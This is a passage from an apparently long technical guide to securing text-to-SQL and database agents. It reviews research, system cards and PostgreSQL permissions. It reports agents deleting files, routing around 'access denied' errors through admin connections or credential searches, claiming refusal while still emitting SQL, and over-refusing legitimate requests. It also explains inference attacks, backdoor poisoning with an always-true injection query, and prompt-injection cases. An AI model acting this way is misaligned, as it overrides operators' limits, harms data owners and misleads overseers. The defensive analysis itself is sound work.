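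The conversation matters because of inference attacks, in which someone works out protected data by combining answers that are each permitted. In the shop, a rule might forbid listing the customers who have disputed a payment. A user could still identify them by asking for the names of all customers, then for those without a dispute, and checking who is missing from the second list.

Real examples of such attacks are scarce, so Liu and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, write artificial ones. They first generated privacy rules for 2,000 artificial databases. Some rules protected a column, some protected particular rows, and some forbade combinations, such as a student's name together with a learning disability. The model then wrote sequences of queries that break these rules, following nine patterns. These include comparing a full list with a partial one,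 narrowing a search step by step, and hiding the attack among unrelated questions.

The rest of the conversations were harmless. Many resembled the attacks but lacked a query that the attack needed, so that the trained model could not simply refuse anything that looked suspicious. Finally, the model translated the queries into ordinary questions. The final dataset contained 28,883 conversations of one to three questions each, with written reasoning about the privacy risk and the SQL.

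In the first stage of training, called the reasoning warm-up, a smaller model learned to imitate these examples. In the second, the warmed-up model wrote eight answers to each training question. A program compared each answer's safety judgement with the known label and ran its SQL to see whether the result matched the reference. Answers that passed both checks were then paired with answers that failed, as preferred and rejected examples.

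The model learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization, or DPO, which minimises

−log σ( β [ r(y₊) − r(y₋) ] ), with r(y) = log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the warmed-up model assigns to it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

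Liu and colleagues changed how the pairs are built and call their method alternating preference optimization. When a candidate contains correct SQL but wrongly judges an attack to be safe, they replace its SQL reasoning with that of the preferred answer, so that the pair differs only in the safety judgement. Other pairs differ only in the SQL. Without this step, training can waste effort on distinguishing between two correct ways of writing the same query. The final stage needed only about 3,600 pairs for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 3,300 for a Qwen model with 7 billion.

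Liu and colleagues tested the models on two sets of questions. SecureSQL, an earlier set created partly by the same researchers, has 932 examples from 34 subject areas. They made the second set, ShieldSQL, for this study, using the same process that produced their training data. It has 540 conversations covering all nine patterns, and four computer science students checked them. The table shows how often the Llama model correctly judged whether a request was safe, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison.

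| Model | SecureSQL | ShieldSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| After the warm-up only | 57.8% | 75.6% |
| Warm-up and ordinary DPO | 59.9% | 77.8% |
| Warm-up and alternating preference optimization | 64.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 60.2% | 79.1% |

The Qwen model improved from 52.2% to 63.1% on SecureSQL and from 69.1% to 81.9% on ShieldSQL. Overtaking GPT-4o is impressive for such small models, but the two tests support very different conclusions about how well the training works. ShieldSQL was made with the same generator as the training data and uses the same nine attack patterns. SecureSQL overlaps less with the training data, and the Llama model still misjudged more than a third of its requests, even with only two possible answers.

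A single accuracy figure can also hide whether a model rejects too many safe requests or misses too many attacks. On SecureSQL, an untrained CodeLlama model with 34 billion parameters recognised 95.5% of direct attacks but accepted only 8.1% of safe requests. The untrained Qwen model recognised only 15.0% of direct attacks but accepted 95.3% of safe requests. Their overall accuracies were almost the same, at 50.9% and 52.2%.

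Liu and colleagues add a reliability score that subtracts points for wrong SQL, needless refusals and missed attacks. The published formula also subtracts a point for a fully correct answer, which looks like a misprint. Training raised the Llama model's score from −40.7 to −24.4 on SecureSQL and from −43.9 to −13.8 on ShieldSQL.

During training, the model writes SQL even for requests it classifies as unsafe, because Liu and colleagues found that it learned SQL poorly from the safe examples alone. In use, a rule outside the model must therefore check the classification and withhold the query if the request is unsafe. If an operator connected the model directly to a query runner without this rule, the database would receive the unsafe queries too.

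SafeNLIDB's rules cover who may learn which information, and they do not teach a model to avoid deleting data. An agent could follow all of them and still delete every row in the `orders` table. Liu and colleagues suggest GRPO with rewards for several goals as future work.

### Teaching a model who may see what

Many shops would give a warehouse worker access to orders but not to customers' email addresses. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can follow such rules. They invented four roles for each database they used from Spider and BIRD, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. A program checked whether each role had access to the tables and columns needed to answer each question. The model had to write the query if the role had that access and refuse otherwise.

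Klisura and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, a single model receives the access policy in its prompt and decides whether to allow the request. In the second, one model writes the query and another, the verifier, checks it against the policy. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. They used only data from Spider for this fine-tuning.

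They scored refusals with a measure called F1. Precision P is the share of refusals that were justified, and recall R is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Say the shop's agent receives 100 requests, of which 40 are forbidden. It refuses 50, including 36 of the forbidden ones. Its precision is 36/50 = 0.72, its recall is 36/40 = 0.90, and its F1 is 0.80. Fourteen people with legitimate requests get no answer, and four people see data they should not see. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, but it weights them equally, and an operator may care far more about the four leaks.

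The model Mistral-7B shows the contrast between the designs most clearly:

| Design | Refusal F1 on Spider | Refusal F1 on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 0.599 | 0.552 |
| Mistral writes, GPT-4o-mini verifies | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuned on Spider | 0.933 | 0.663 |

Fine-tuning gave the best result on databases like those in the training data. It also made the model much better at writing permitted queries, and on Spider 75.6% of these returned the correct result. Much of the advantage disappeared on BIRD, which has larger databases and longer policies. Precision was 0.562, so almost half of the refusals were mistaken. The model also let through about a fifth of the forbidden requests.

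An F1 of 0.663 is slightly below what a program would score by refusing every request on a test where half of the requests are forbidden. That program would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Klisura and colleagues do not state the proportion of forbidden requests for BIRD, but one of their verifiers refused 97% of them with a precision of 0.49, as would be expected if it refused nearly every request and about half were forbidden.

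Every design scored lower with longer policies. The short policies averaged about 2,700 characters and the long ones 22,700, a realistic length for a company with many users and tables. F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for a prompted GPT-4o-mini that had seen a few examples, from 0.90 to 0.69 for the pair of models, and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned Mistral. The precision and recall published for the fine-tuned Mistral on long policies imply an F1 of about 0.46, lower than the reported 0.55.

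With long policies, the verifier still refused 97% of the forbidden requests, but its precision dropped from 0.86 to 0.53 because it also refused many legitimate ones. The fine-tuned model's recall fell from 0.90 to 0.475, so it let through more than half of the forbidden requests. Users would complain about the wrongful refusals but would have no reason to complain when a forbidden request was let through.

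Klisura and colleagues also report that Mistral sometimes began its reply with "Access Denied" and then wrote the query anyway. A person reading the reply would take it for a refusal, but if the operator's code runs any SQL it finds in the reply, the database will still execute the query.

### What the laboratories report about coding agents

Companies that build general-purpose models train them to avoid destructive actions, mostly those involving files and cloud services. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents were more likely to destroy data when they came across changes the user had made while they were working. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the agent for not undoing them. It also instructed the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

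According to OwnYourAI, a company that writes about business uses of AI, the model scored 0.88 on OpenAI's test of how well models avoid destructive actions, compared with 0.76 for its predecessor and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. The training may explain the higher score, but the models also differ in other ways.

A later model, GPT-5.6, nevertheless deleted users' files in a handful of reported cases, according to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the agent had full access to the computer, with no sandbox to isolate it and limit what it could touch. It tried to create a temporary folder by redirecting HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, and deleted the personal folder by mistake. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* adds that the model was somewhat more likely to alter unrelated files, although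 OpenAI considered serious failures uncommon.

An agent can respect every change the user makes and still be wrong about which folder a setting refers to, so this mistake has little in common with undoing a user's edits. According to 0dev, an anonymous news digest, OpenAI responded with new instructions, stricter automatic checks on deletion commands and more reinforcement learning. If so, OpenAI did not rely on training alone even after it had a precise description of the error.

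OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes broader training, in which the model works through many examples of how OpenAI's principles apply in practice, including common sense in agent work and resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI also trains it to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user.

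OpenAI then tested the model in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, where every task had a safe solution. In this test, the confirmation policy, a written instruction, lowered the older model GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive actions from 2.9% to zero. GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions with or without the policy. The policy did not eliminate data leaks. GPT-5.6 Sol's leak rate fell from 14.1% to 8.8%, while GPT-6 Astra's was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

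Another test is particularly relevant to databases because it examines what an agent does after an obstacle such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the obstacle in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but the same persistence could lead an agent whose DELETE has failed to search for another password.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding work, with another model simulating the tools. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses (0.063%) as serious, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The serious category includes deleting cloud data without approval. In one flagged case, a user had asked for fake users in a staging workspace. When the normal route rejected the request, the agent used an administrative connection to write the records directly into the database. The monitor flagged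 GPT-6 Astra for credential searches more often than its predecessor, which is worrying after the PocketOS loss.

OpenAI warns that a test without failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of recognising the replayed tasks as a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the older model. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the older model. The difference therefore does not seem to depend on test awareness, at least as far as that awareness appears in the model's written reasoning.

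Anthropic tests for similar behaviour. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final version of Claude Mythos attempted destructive behaviour in 0.3% of cases in a test of actions on production systems, and was less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding work. According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic was mainly concerned about "reckless" action, where the model pursues the user's goal and ignores obvious or stated safety limits. This fits the database losses well, since those agents were trying to finish a task. But the 0.3% can't be used as an estimate for an agent in the shop, because Anthropic selected the test cases itself.

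These tests show that developers can reduce destructive behaviour in agents, so similar training would plausibly help with databases. However, none of them measures how often a current model destroys data through SQL, so operators cannot get a failure rate from them.

### Poisoned training data

Training can also introduce harmful behaviour. Text-to-SQL developers often fine-tune a public model on a public dataset, and an attacker may have tampered with either. *ToxicSQL* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, uses a backdoor to make a text-to-SQL model produce SQL injection queries.

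In general, such an attack works as follows. The attacker adds a small number of examples to a dataset, each with a trigger such as an unusual phrase or punctuation mark. The paired SQL contains something harmful, perhaps a condition that is always true:

```sql
SELECT id, total_cents FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 7 OR 1 = 1;
```

This query returns every customer's orders instead of only customer 7's. A model fine-tuned on the data learns to write normal SQL for normal questions and harmful SQL for questions that contain the trigger. If the developer tests it only on normal questions, its accuracy looks fine.

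The execution reward offers no protection if the attacker also controls the reference queries. The training program would run the malicious reference, obtain everybody's orders, and give the full reward to a model whose query also obtained them. Testing on extra copies of the database would not help, because the model's query and the reference would return the same results on all of them.

Before training, a developer can parse the reference queries and flag any that write to the database or contain a condition that is always true. This catches crude examples, but a subtle one may only join an unnecessary table or omit the filter on the customer. A developer who downloads a trained model may have no training data to inspect. Permissions still limit the damage in both cases. If row-level security applies to the customer's connection, an always-true condition returns only rows the customer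 is already allowed to see.

### When a run-time block would do instead

One general argument against relying on training for safety is that if a program can recognise violations precisely enough to penalise them during training, an operator can use the same program to block them in live queries. Training would then be most useful for harms that no formal rule describes, but there is no precise way to score the model on those harms.

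The first half of the argument is convincing for access rules. Klisura and colleagues used a program to check whether a role had access to the tables and columns each request needed, and they used the results as training labels. PostgreSQL can make the same check. Their BIRD policies consist of GRANT statements, which the database enforces exactly, whether the policy is 2,700 or 22,700 characters long. Training a model on these policies may help it explain a refusal or avoid queries the database would reject, but using the model in place of the permissions would be a mistake. The same is true for a flat ban on DROP, which the operator can enforce by making sure that `shop_agent` owns no tables.

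The argument is weaker when the developer knows something in training that the operator cannot know later. OpenAI could reward its agent for preserving a user's edits because it had created the simulated user and knew which edits mattered. Rai and colleagues could detect a query that got the right result by luck because they had the reference query. A developer could build hundreds of practice shops, decide in advance which orders are junk, and score the agent exactly by comparing each database before and after its work. In the live shop, nobody has a list of the correct deletions, so the operator cannot use one to block the wrong ones. Training can add a great deal in such cases, even though its signal is strong.

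How well the training works in the live shop depends on how closely that shop resembles the practice ones. In published results, the SafeNLIDB Llama model and the fine-tuned Mistral both did much worse on tests that differed more from their training data.

Some decisions depend on unstated wishes. For example, if five orders with negative totals stop the nightly report, they might be errors that the agent should delete, or refunds that the accountant needs. A human or a second model can judge the agent's choice in training, but such judgements are less consistent than a comparison of query results, and the agent can learn to satisfy the judge without choosing well. This weaker training signal still has some use, since GPT-6 Astra, trained partly on examples of good judgement, did better than its predecessor in ambiguous workplace tasks.

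Training can also make permissions more effective. A permission blocks only one route to the data, so it protects the data better if training makes the agent more likely to report the resulting error than to look for another route.

Training cannot cap the damage from a single run. If a company ran 1,000 tasks a day and its agent misbehaved as often as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's replay, it could expect about four serious incidents a week. Some might involve a DELETE on live data. `shop_agent` could not run that statement if it lacked permission to delete, whatever the model had learned in training.

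## Giving the agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its task needs. Writing those permissions into the prompt does not ensure that the model will follow them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) measured how often 13 models broke such rules. Each model received a question, a job role such as "Sales Analyst", and a list of the tables, columns and operations open to that role. GPT-5 wrote a forbidden query in 2.6% of cases on Spider and in 17.8% on LiveSQLBench, a harder set that includes write operations. On BIRD, the policies ruled out about 65% of requests, and a 7-billion-parameter text-to-SQL model from Snowflake wrote a forbidden query in 65.1% of cases, so it apparently refused almost nothing.

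Newer models may follow such rules better, but permissions in the database hold whichever model writes the query.

### From a task list to a role

The operator starts by listing the agent's tasks. Suppose the shop wants an agent to summarise support notes with the customers' names, mark paid orders as shipped, and report revenue by country. None of these tasks requires reading email addresses or deleting anything.

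Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends a separate account for each agent, and separate accounts for reading sensitive data and for writing logs or temporary files. The shop can apply the same idea by creating one role for notes and shipping and another for reports. In PostgreSQL, a role that can log in is an account:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN;
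GRANT SELECT ON orders, support_notes TO shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, name) ON customers TO shop_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON orders TO shop_agent;

CREATE ROLE shop_reports LOGIN;
```

The third line gives the agent access to two columns of `customers` but not to the email addresses. If an operator instead granted access to the whole table and then revoked it for the `email` column, the agent could still read every address, and neither command would produce an error. According to Crunchy Data's *GRANT*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual page, revoking a right on one column has no effect on a grant for the whole table.

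Column grants can confuse an agent. `SELECT * FROM customers` now fails because the asterisk includes `email`. The error message reports only that the role lacks permission for the table, so the agent may conclude that it can't read customers' names either. The operator can reduce these failures by describing only the permitted columns in the prompt, although Fei and Yang found that this kind of filtering does not reliably prevent forbidden queries.

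A role can also have rights that nobody granted to it by name, either from another role it belongs to or from PUBLIC, which stands for every role on the server. By default, PUBLIC can call any new function. Some functions run with their owner's rights, so the agent may be able to use them to change data that it could not change directly.

### Views and row-level security

The reports need the country from `customers` and the totals from `orders`, but no names. A view, which is a stored query that other queries can treat as a table, can supply exactly that:

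```sql
CREATE VIEW recent_orders WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT o.id, o.created_at, o.status, o.total_cents, c.country
FROM orders o JOIN customers c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.created_at >= now() - interval '2 years';

GRANT SELECT ON recent_orders TO shop_reports;
```

PostgreSQL by default reads the two tables with the rights of the view's owner, so `shop_reports` needs no rights on them. Without the `security_barrier` option, PostgreSQL may run a function from the agent's query on hidden rows before the view filters them out, and the function could reveal their contents.

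Row-level security restricts the rows of the table itself. The shop can use it to prevent the harm that Summers and colleagues described, a record that jumps to a state it should not reach:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY agent_reads ON orders FOR SELECT TO shop_agent
  USING (true);

CREATE POLICY agent_ships ON orders FOR UPDATE TO shop_agent
  USING (status = 'paid')
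  WITH CHECK (status = 'shipped');
```

`USING` tests the existing row, and `WITH CHECK` tests the updated row. `shop_agent` can therefore read every order but can only change an order from paid to shipped.

PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* warns that once row-level security is on, a role without a matching policy sees no rows. If the shop's website uses an account that neither owns `orders` nor has a policy of its own, its order pages will be empty. According to the manual, the policies also don't apply to TRUNCATE, to superusers, or to roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute. The operator must therefore never grant the agent TRUNCATE. The table's owner is normally exempt too, unless the operator adds FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY, and even then the owner can turn the protection off.

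The exemption for owners extends to views. If the owner of `orders` created `recent_orders`, the policies don't restrict what `shop_reports` reads through it. That does no harm here, but it would if the operator relied on a policy to hide rows from the reports. In PostgreSQL 15 and later, the `security_invoker` setting makes a view use the caller's rights instead.

A missing grant produces an error, but a policy that hides rows usually doesn't. If the agent tries to ship an unpaid order that the policy hides, PostgreSQL reports that it updated zero rows. A query on hidden rows returns an empty result, which can mislead the agent into thinking the data doesn't exist. The SaaStr agent ran its destructive commands after some of its queries had come back empty. The operator should tell the agent which rows it cannot see.

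### Testing the refusals

An operator who only checks that the agent can do its work will not notice a permission that is too broad. The test has to include statements that should fail, preferably on a copy of the database:

```sql
SET ROLE shop_agent;
SELECT email FROM customers;                          -- error
DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 42;                     -- error
UPDATE orders SET total_cents = 0 WHERE id = 42;      -- error
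UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = 42;  -- error if 42 is paid
UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped' WHERE id = 43;   -- 0 rows if 43 is unpaid
DROP TABLE support_notes;                             -- error
RESET ROLE;
```

These commands test the role, but the agent may be logging in with a different one. To find out, the operator can send this query through the agent's own query tool:

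```sql
SELECT current_user, rolsuper, rolbypassrls
FROM pg_roles WHERE rolname = current_user;
```

The result should be `shop_agent` followed by two false values. If it shows the account from a quickstart guide, the grants and policies have had no effect on the agent. The operator should also check that `shop_agent` neither owns the tables nor belongs to a role that does.

### Whose rights the database checks

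An operator can choose from three identities for the agent. One is a role of the agent's own. Many agents instead use a service account, a login that several programs share, and others connect with the rights of the person making the request.

| Identity | Rights that apply | Name in the audit log | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything that any of its programs needs | The shared account | The agent can delete data because another program has to |
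| The agent's own role | What the agent's tasks need | The agent's role | One user obtains data that only another may see |
| The person asking | Everything that person may do | The person | Planted text can use all of that person's rights |

Service accounts with broad rights are common. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases. For 207 of them (81.5%), the set-up instructions specified more privileges than the operations in the server's code needed. Forty-seven specified root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of those servers contained only SELECT and INSERT operations. One recommended a superuser account for reading three tables of metadata. The 81.5% figure may be somewhat too high, because some servers run whatever SQL the model writes, and those operations do not appear in the code.

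Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes how an agent can connect to the database as the user who made the request. The user signs in, and the MCP server exchanges the user's sign-in token for one that the database accepts. The database then checks the user's permissions and records the user's name, with the application in a separate field. Microsoft does not allow cached responses in this mode, since they could give one user an answer prepared for another. Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* describes putting the user's identity into the database session, where SQL code can use it to filter rows, though someone still has to write the filters.

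This works well for employees who already have database permissions. A shop's customers normally have none, and creating a database account for each of 100,000 customers is impractical. A common solution is to store the customer's number in a session setting and write a row-level policy that reads it. This is safe as long as the application writes all the SQL, but an agent that writes its own SQL can change the setting with one command and gain access to another customer's rows.

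### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that acts for someone with fewer rights. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the original example. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected folder, which also held the billing file. A user without access to that folder ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for its debugging output. The compiler overwrote the billing file because the operating system checked the compiler's rights and not the user's.

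The paper's formal definition has a user U, a deputy D, and a privilege (o, r), the right to perform operation r on object o. A confused deputy occurs when

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U), (o, r) ∈ Priv(D),

and D uses the privilege as a consequence of U's request. In the shop, U could be customer 7, who asks a support agent for customer 8's orders. The agent's role can read all orders, so PostgreSQL returns them.

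*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent, unlike the compiler, makes decisions that depend on the prompt and vary from run to run, and that the harmful request can arrive inside a document instead of coming from the user. When it does, U is the document's author, which limits the benefit of connecting as the person asking. In the Supabase demonstration, a customer's note directed a developer's agent. A developer may well have permission to read `customers`, in which case using the developer's own rights would not have stopped the leak.

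A safer design allows an action only if the person's permissions and the agent's task both allow it. PostgreSQL has no setting for this, but the operator can give each employee's agent a role with fewer permissions than the employee's own. For example, an agent reading support notes for a developer could connect through a role that cannot read email addresses, even if the developer can.

Separate roles lose much of their value if one agent can instruct another. *Authorization Architectures* describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without saying that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The shop would have the same problem if its reporting agent could send requests to the agent that ships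 orders.

### Free SQL or a fixed set of operations

The operator can also stop the agent from writing SQL at all. Instead of a general query tool, the agent receives a few prepared operations with blanks to fill in, such as:

```sql
-- ship_order(order_id)
UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped'
WHERE id = $1 AND status = 'paid';

-- my_open_orders()
SELECT id, status, total_cents FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $1 AND status <> 'delivered';
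```

In `ship_order`, the model supplies the order number, and each call changes at most one order. In `my_open_orders`, the application fills in the customer's number from the login, so the model cannot retrieve anyone else's orders. Google Cloud recommends this design for a chat agent that looks up customers' orders, and says that instructing the agent to enforce the access rules is usually not enough. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes a tool server that automatically takes such values from the user's sign-in token.

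An attacker may still be able to change the values passed to an operation, even when the operation itself is fixed in advance. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL, a defence that sets the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. In the test, a homeowner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID, so the agent made the planned sequence of calls but gave the attacker access.

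*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are permitted. An agent with a refund tool can therefore send a well-formed refund to an attacker's account.

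Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each value with a list that the operator wrote in advance and the model cannot change. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, as well as 29 unauthorised calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and tried again. An earlier version had accepted "not a number" as a payment amount because it only checked whether the amount was above the limit. The shop can put similar checks in the operation itself, as `ship_order` does with the order's status.

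An agent limited to fixed operations can answer only the questions someone expected. The manager's question about cancelled orders would need its own operation, and the agent could not look up the spelling of `cancelled`. A company with a few hundred kinds of question would have to write and maintain a few hundred operations. The restriction matters little to customers, who mostly want to know where their order is, but it removes most of an analyst's reason to have an agent.

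Letting an agent write free SQL can also make it less useful when permissions are tight. Fei and Yang measured how often a model returned a correct and permitted query when the request was allowed. GPT-5 did so for 67.6% of such requests on Spider, 59.3% on BIRD and 28.7% on LiveSQLBench. Most of the shortfall seems to come from ordinary SQL errors, and GPT-5 wrongly refused fewer than 5% of all requests on each set. Some models also wrote queries that used a forbidden column when a permitted query would have answered the question. The database rejects such queries, so the user gets no answer.

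Google offers a compromise in AlloyDB, its version of PostgreSQL. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes views with a blank for the user's identity:

```sql
CREATE VIEW my_orders WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT id, created_at, status, total_cents
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $@app_end_userid;
```

The agent can write any SELECT query on `my_orders`, but the application supplies the customer's number separately. AlloyDB also restricts what the query may contain, to keep it from reading data outside the view. A single database role with access to the view but not the table can then serve all customers. A customer could ask for a monthly spending total that no programmer had planned for, and the total would still include only their own orders. Ordinary PostgreSQL lacks this feature, so using it makes the shop dependent on a particular host.

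### What permissions cannot express

A grant allows a kind of operation on a table, and row-level security can restrict it to certain rows, but neither limits how many of those rows one statement can change. If the shop let `shop_agent` delete orders so that it could remove a single test order, the agent could also run `DELETE FROM orders;`. Even the shipping policy lets the agent mark every paid order as shipped if it omits the WHERE clause. The operator can add a trigger, code that runs whenever a table changes, to count the affected rows and raise an error if the count exceeds a limit. Because the limit applies to each statement separately, it wouldn't stop an agent that repeats a small mistake many times.

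The database also has no record of what the user meant. In the staging task that Kaya and colleagues set, the database would accept a mistaken DELETE on the live table if the agent's role could delete from both copies of the shop. PostgreSQL makes this mistake easier, because roles belong to the whole server and every role may by default connect to every database on it. Table grants are separate for each database, but an operator may run the same set-up script on both. The safer arrangement is a different role and password for each copy, and a closed door to the live one:

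```sql
REVOKE CONNECT ON DATABASE shop_live FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop_live TO shop_website;
```

Separate servers would be safer still. An agent that does only reporting can use a read-only role, which removes the question of deletion altogether.

Read permission also doesn't limit what the agent uses the data for. `shop_agent` needs customers' names to summarise their complaints, but the same permission lets it print the full customer list for anyone who asks.

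### Credentials within the agent's reach

These limits apply only to the login the agent was given. If the agent can find a more powerful login, it can use that login's rights, as happened at PocketOS. Ma and colleagues found credentials that appeared to work written directly into 46 of the 254 repositories they studied (18.1%), including 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings. One server used a root password from its own code whenever the operator had not set one. Deleting such a password from the current files leaves it in the project's history, so the operator has to change it.

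The agent may also be able to reach files that its settings appear to block. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 configurations of three coding agents on a list of 599 sensitive outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project. OpenCode's planning mode, which restricts ordinary file editing but keeps the command line, could produce the same 537 outcomes as its normal working mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the command line, and there the number fell from 552 to 76. A mode called "plan" or "read-only" therefore does not by itself make it safe for the shop to leave a database owner's password on the agent's machine.

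The operator should keep the agent's database password in the process that runs its queries, and run that process under an operating system account whose files the agent cannot open. Passwords for the database account that owns the tables should be kept on another machine. If credentials expire after an hour or so, a leaked one can do less damage.

### MAP: a ceiling for each server process

Some operators cannot easily give each MCP server its own role, perhaps because several servers from different suppliers already share one account. Ma and colleagues designed MAP for this situation, though they call separate accounts a strong baseline. MAP enforces "runtime intent", their term for the kinds of operation an operator assigned to a server in advance. It does not try to infer what a user wants at a given moment.

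The operator assigns each server process a ceiling from three ordered levels. READONLY permits SELECT. WRITE adds INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE, and ADMIN adds CREATE, DROP, ALTER and TRUNCATE. When a process p sends a message m to the database, a program in the Linux kernel reads the first SQL keyword and works out the level C(m) that it requires. With P(p) as the ceiling of the process, MAP allows the message only if

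C(m) ≤ P(p).

If the process fails the check, the machine's network layer blocks the message. The check works even if the server logs in as a superuser, because it looks at the process and ignores the account. A permitted message still has to satisfy the database's own permissions.

In a demonstration, hostile text led an analytics server with an administrator's credential to drop a table of users. With a READONLY ceiling, the same attempt failed, and the MySQL log contained no trace of it. MAP also correctly classified all 2,000 queries in a controlled test. Ma and colleagues got 123 of the 254 servers to run, and all the legitimate operations they tried on these still worked. The average query took 28 microseconds (4.4%) longer, and median throughput fell by 13.6%. The slowest queries were delayed most, with latency at the 99th percentile rising by about 40%.

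The three levels are very coarse. MAP would stop an agent with a WRITE ceiling from dropping `orders`, but not from deleting every row in it. MAP also classifies a message by its first keyword alone, which causes problems that the tests did not cover. According to the published design, a read that begins with WITH, a common form in analytical SQL, counts as ADMIN, so MAP would block it for a reporting agent. PostgreSQL accepts several statements in one message, so a message that starts with SELECT and continues with DROP would apparently count as a read. Messages in formats that MAP does not recognise pass through unchecked. An operator who can create PostgreSQL roles gets finer control from them and can use MAP as a second barrier.

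### SEAgent: rules about where information flows

SEAgent, a framework that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, takes into account what the agent read before it wrote a statement, which ordinary database permissions do not. It uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that the programs governed by them cannot change.

The administrator first labels each tool by whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its effects are, whether its output is personal, and whether outsiders can influence that output. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has moved between users, agents and tools, and checks it against its policies before each tool call. One policy blocks a moderately or highly sensitive write if unfiltered external content came earlier on the path. In the shop, the administrator could create a separate tool for reading `support_notes`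 and label its output as unfiltered. SEAgent would then stop an agent that had just read the notes from changing orders. The notes would need their own tool because the labels apply to tools, and a general query tool reads every table.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of prompt injection attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on InjecAgent, where up to 80% of attacks in one category had succeeded without protection. They had no large test set for confused deputy attacks and used a single case. In that case, a web search agent from an untrusted source sent a trusted agent a request to unlock the front door, and SEAgent blocked the call because the requesting agent was labeled "unfiltered".

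SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks, about 5% of those that needed three or more tools, and none of the simpler ones. It blocked both after the agent had read Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so that would also remove a protection. With its memory component switched on, SEAgent made fewer correct calls than an unprotected agent in two-tool tasks (50.0% against 74.4%). It did slightly better in one-tool tasks (77.8% against 75.8%) and clearly better in tasks with three or more tools (77.8% against 66.7%).

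The perfect scores depend on accurate labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. The labels do not change while the agent runs. If no policy matches a call, SEAgent allows it, whereas PostgreSQL refuses anything that nobody has granted. A user can also respond to a warning by permanently allowing the same pattern, which makes the access control less mandatory.

Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker prompts it to. Their policies therefore check for untrusted or personal content being passed to a tool. No account of the four recorded losses mentions such content, so these policies probably would not have blocked the deletions.

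## Read-only connections, replicas and disposable copies

An agent that only answers questions does not need to write to the database, so the operator can give it a read-only connection. Engineers use "read-only" for at least four different arrangements, and the agent can undo some of them with its own SQL.

### Four kinds of read-only access

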